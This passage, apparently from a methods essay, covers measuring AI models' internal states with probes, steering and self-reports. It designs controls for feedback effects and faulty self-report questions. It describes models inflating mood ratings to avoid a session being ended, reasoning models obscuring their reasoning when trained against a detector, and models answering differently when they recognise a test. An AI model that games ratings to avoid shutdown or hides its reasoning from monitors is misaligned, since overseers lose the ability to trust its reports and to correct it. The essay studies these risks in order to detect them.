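In neurofeedback, the score becomes part of the conversation, and the same would happen if an operator showed a model its own mood readings. This breaks the Kalman filter's assumption that the noise in a reading is unrelated to the state's next step. Suppose the state is 5 and a noisy reading of 8 appears in the conversation. If the state then moves a fifth of the way towards 8, it becomes 5.6, so the measurement error has raised the actual state by 0.6.

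The analyst can correct for this by including the displayed number, which is known, in the filter's prediction. How strongly the model responds to the number is unknown, but the analyst can estimate it by showing random numbers in copies of the conversation. Some copies should show no numbers, so that the effect of seeing a number can be separated from other effects. Aoki and colleagues showed a score in every session, so they couldn't separate the effect of receiving scores from the effect of repeating a sentence 50 times.

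Telling a model how a score works doesn't necessarily give it more influence over the score. In experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, this information rarely helped the models when the sentence was fixed, and with safety probes it made their performance worse.

The consequences attached to a reading may matter more than displaying it. Lindsey replaced the instruction to think about a word with the sentence "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", and the effect on the activations was very similar. This required no training and no actual reward. The effect of naming Anthropic's welfare team suggests that ratings can respond to the situation too.

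If an alarm has consequences, the model could also add an offset that is hard to find by averaging over all turns. Suppose an operator ends any session in which the rating falls below 3, and the model adds 3 points only when its state is that low. If this happens in 2 of 20 turns, the average offset is 0.3 points, less than half a standard error. Averaging only over the turns with low probe scores can suggest an offset where there is none, because some of those scores are low by chance, and at those turns the rating will be higher than the probe score anyway.

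A randomised comparison avoids this. The operator picks half of its test sessions at random and tells the model, only in those sessions, that a low rating will end the session. With 36 sessions in each half, one rating per session and a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.7, so an effect of 2 points would be fairly clear. The announcement might also change the state itself, so the operator should compare the probe scores as well. If the ratings go up and the probe scores don't, an offset is the more likely explanation.

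### Protecting the measurements

The simplest safeguard is to keep some measures out of training and selection, though there is still little direct evidence for it. Ji-An and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's reasoning models began to obscure their written reasoning when the developers trained them to satisfy a detector. The experiment involved text rather than probe scores, but the incentive is the same. A developer should probably also keep some questions unpublished, because a model can learn stock answers to questions that appear in its training data.

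Varying the wording of a question averages out only the errors specific to each wording, so the questions should differ in more than phrasing. Okada and colleagues changed the format as well. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable personality statements were, then made 30 pairs of statements with almost equal ratings. The models had to say which statement in a pair fitted better, so they couldn't improve their image by choosing the more flattering one. This greatly reduced the difference between "honest" answers and answers meant to impress, and the answers still largely recovered how the invented people ranked on each trait. Moods may be harder to pair, since few statements about distress sound as desirable as statements about contentment. An analyst could pair two unpleasant states, such as boredom and worry, but would learn only which is stronger, not how bad either is.

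Changing the answer format can also hide a state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" answer suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in a larger Qwen model. An operator therefore has to test each question in sessions where the state is known before relying on it.

Steering can provide such sessions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, which found that models almost never report injected pain, shows which controls are needed. Its sham runs followed the same procedure without an injection, to measure how often a model reports a change when there is none. Other runs injected random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did, in case the models noticed only the disruption. In a text-only condition, the model saw its altered answer again without the injection. If it names the state just as often there, it is inferring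 the state from the text.

Qwen2.5-32B's reports missed a change that a probe could detect and that affected the model's behaviour. The model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the injection active during the question and the answer made little difference at the usual dose, with at most 1.9% of reports naming pain in any configuration. Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under injected pain and in 16% to 29% under injected sadness. An operator who ran this check before deployment would know not to treat a report of "nothing" as evidence that nothing has changed.

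The same method can mislead if the operator uses it to validate a probe. Adding 2 units of a direction of length 1 raises the score along that direction by 2 at that layer, whatever the model does with it. A fair test produces the state in another way, for example with prompts that differ only in the dose of a painkiller. The test should also resemble an ordinary session, because a model may answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

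Operators could also use the steered sessions to train models to report their states more accurately. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, a small add-on learned to report the injected condition correctly on every held-out task, even though the visible text was the same in all conditions. The training target is the state that the experimenters imposed, so this differs from rewarding a model for pleasant answers. However, the skill transferred poorly to states outside the training set, and the models reported many of them as "nothing". A model trained to report pain and sadness would therefore need a new test before anyone relied on its reports of anger.
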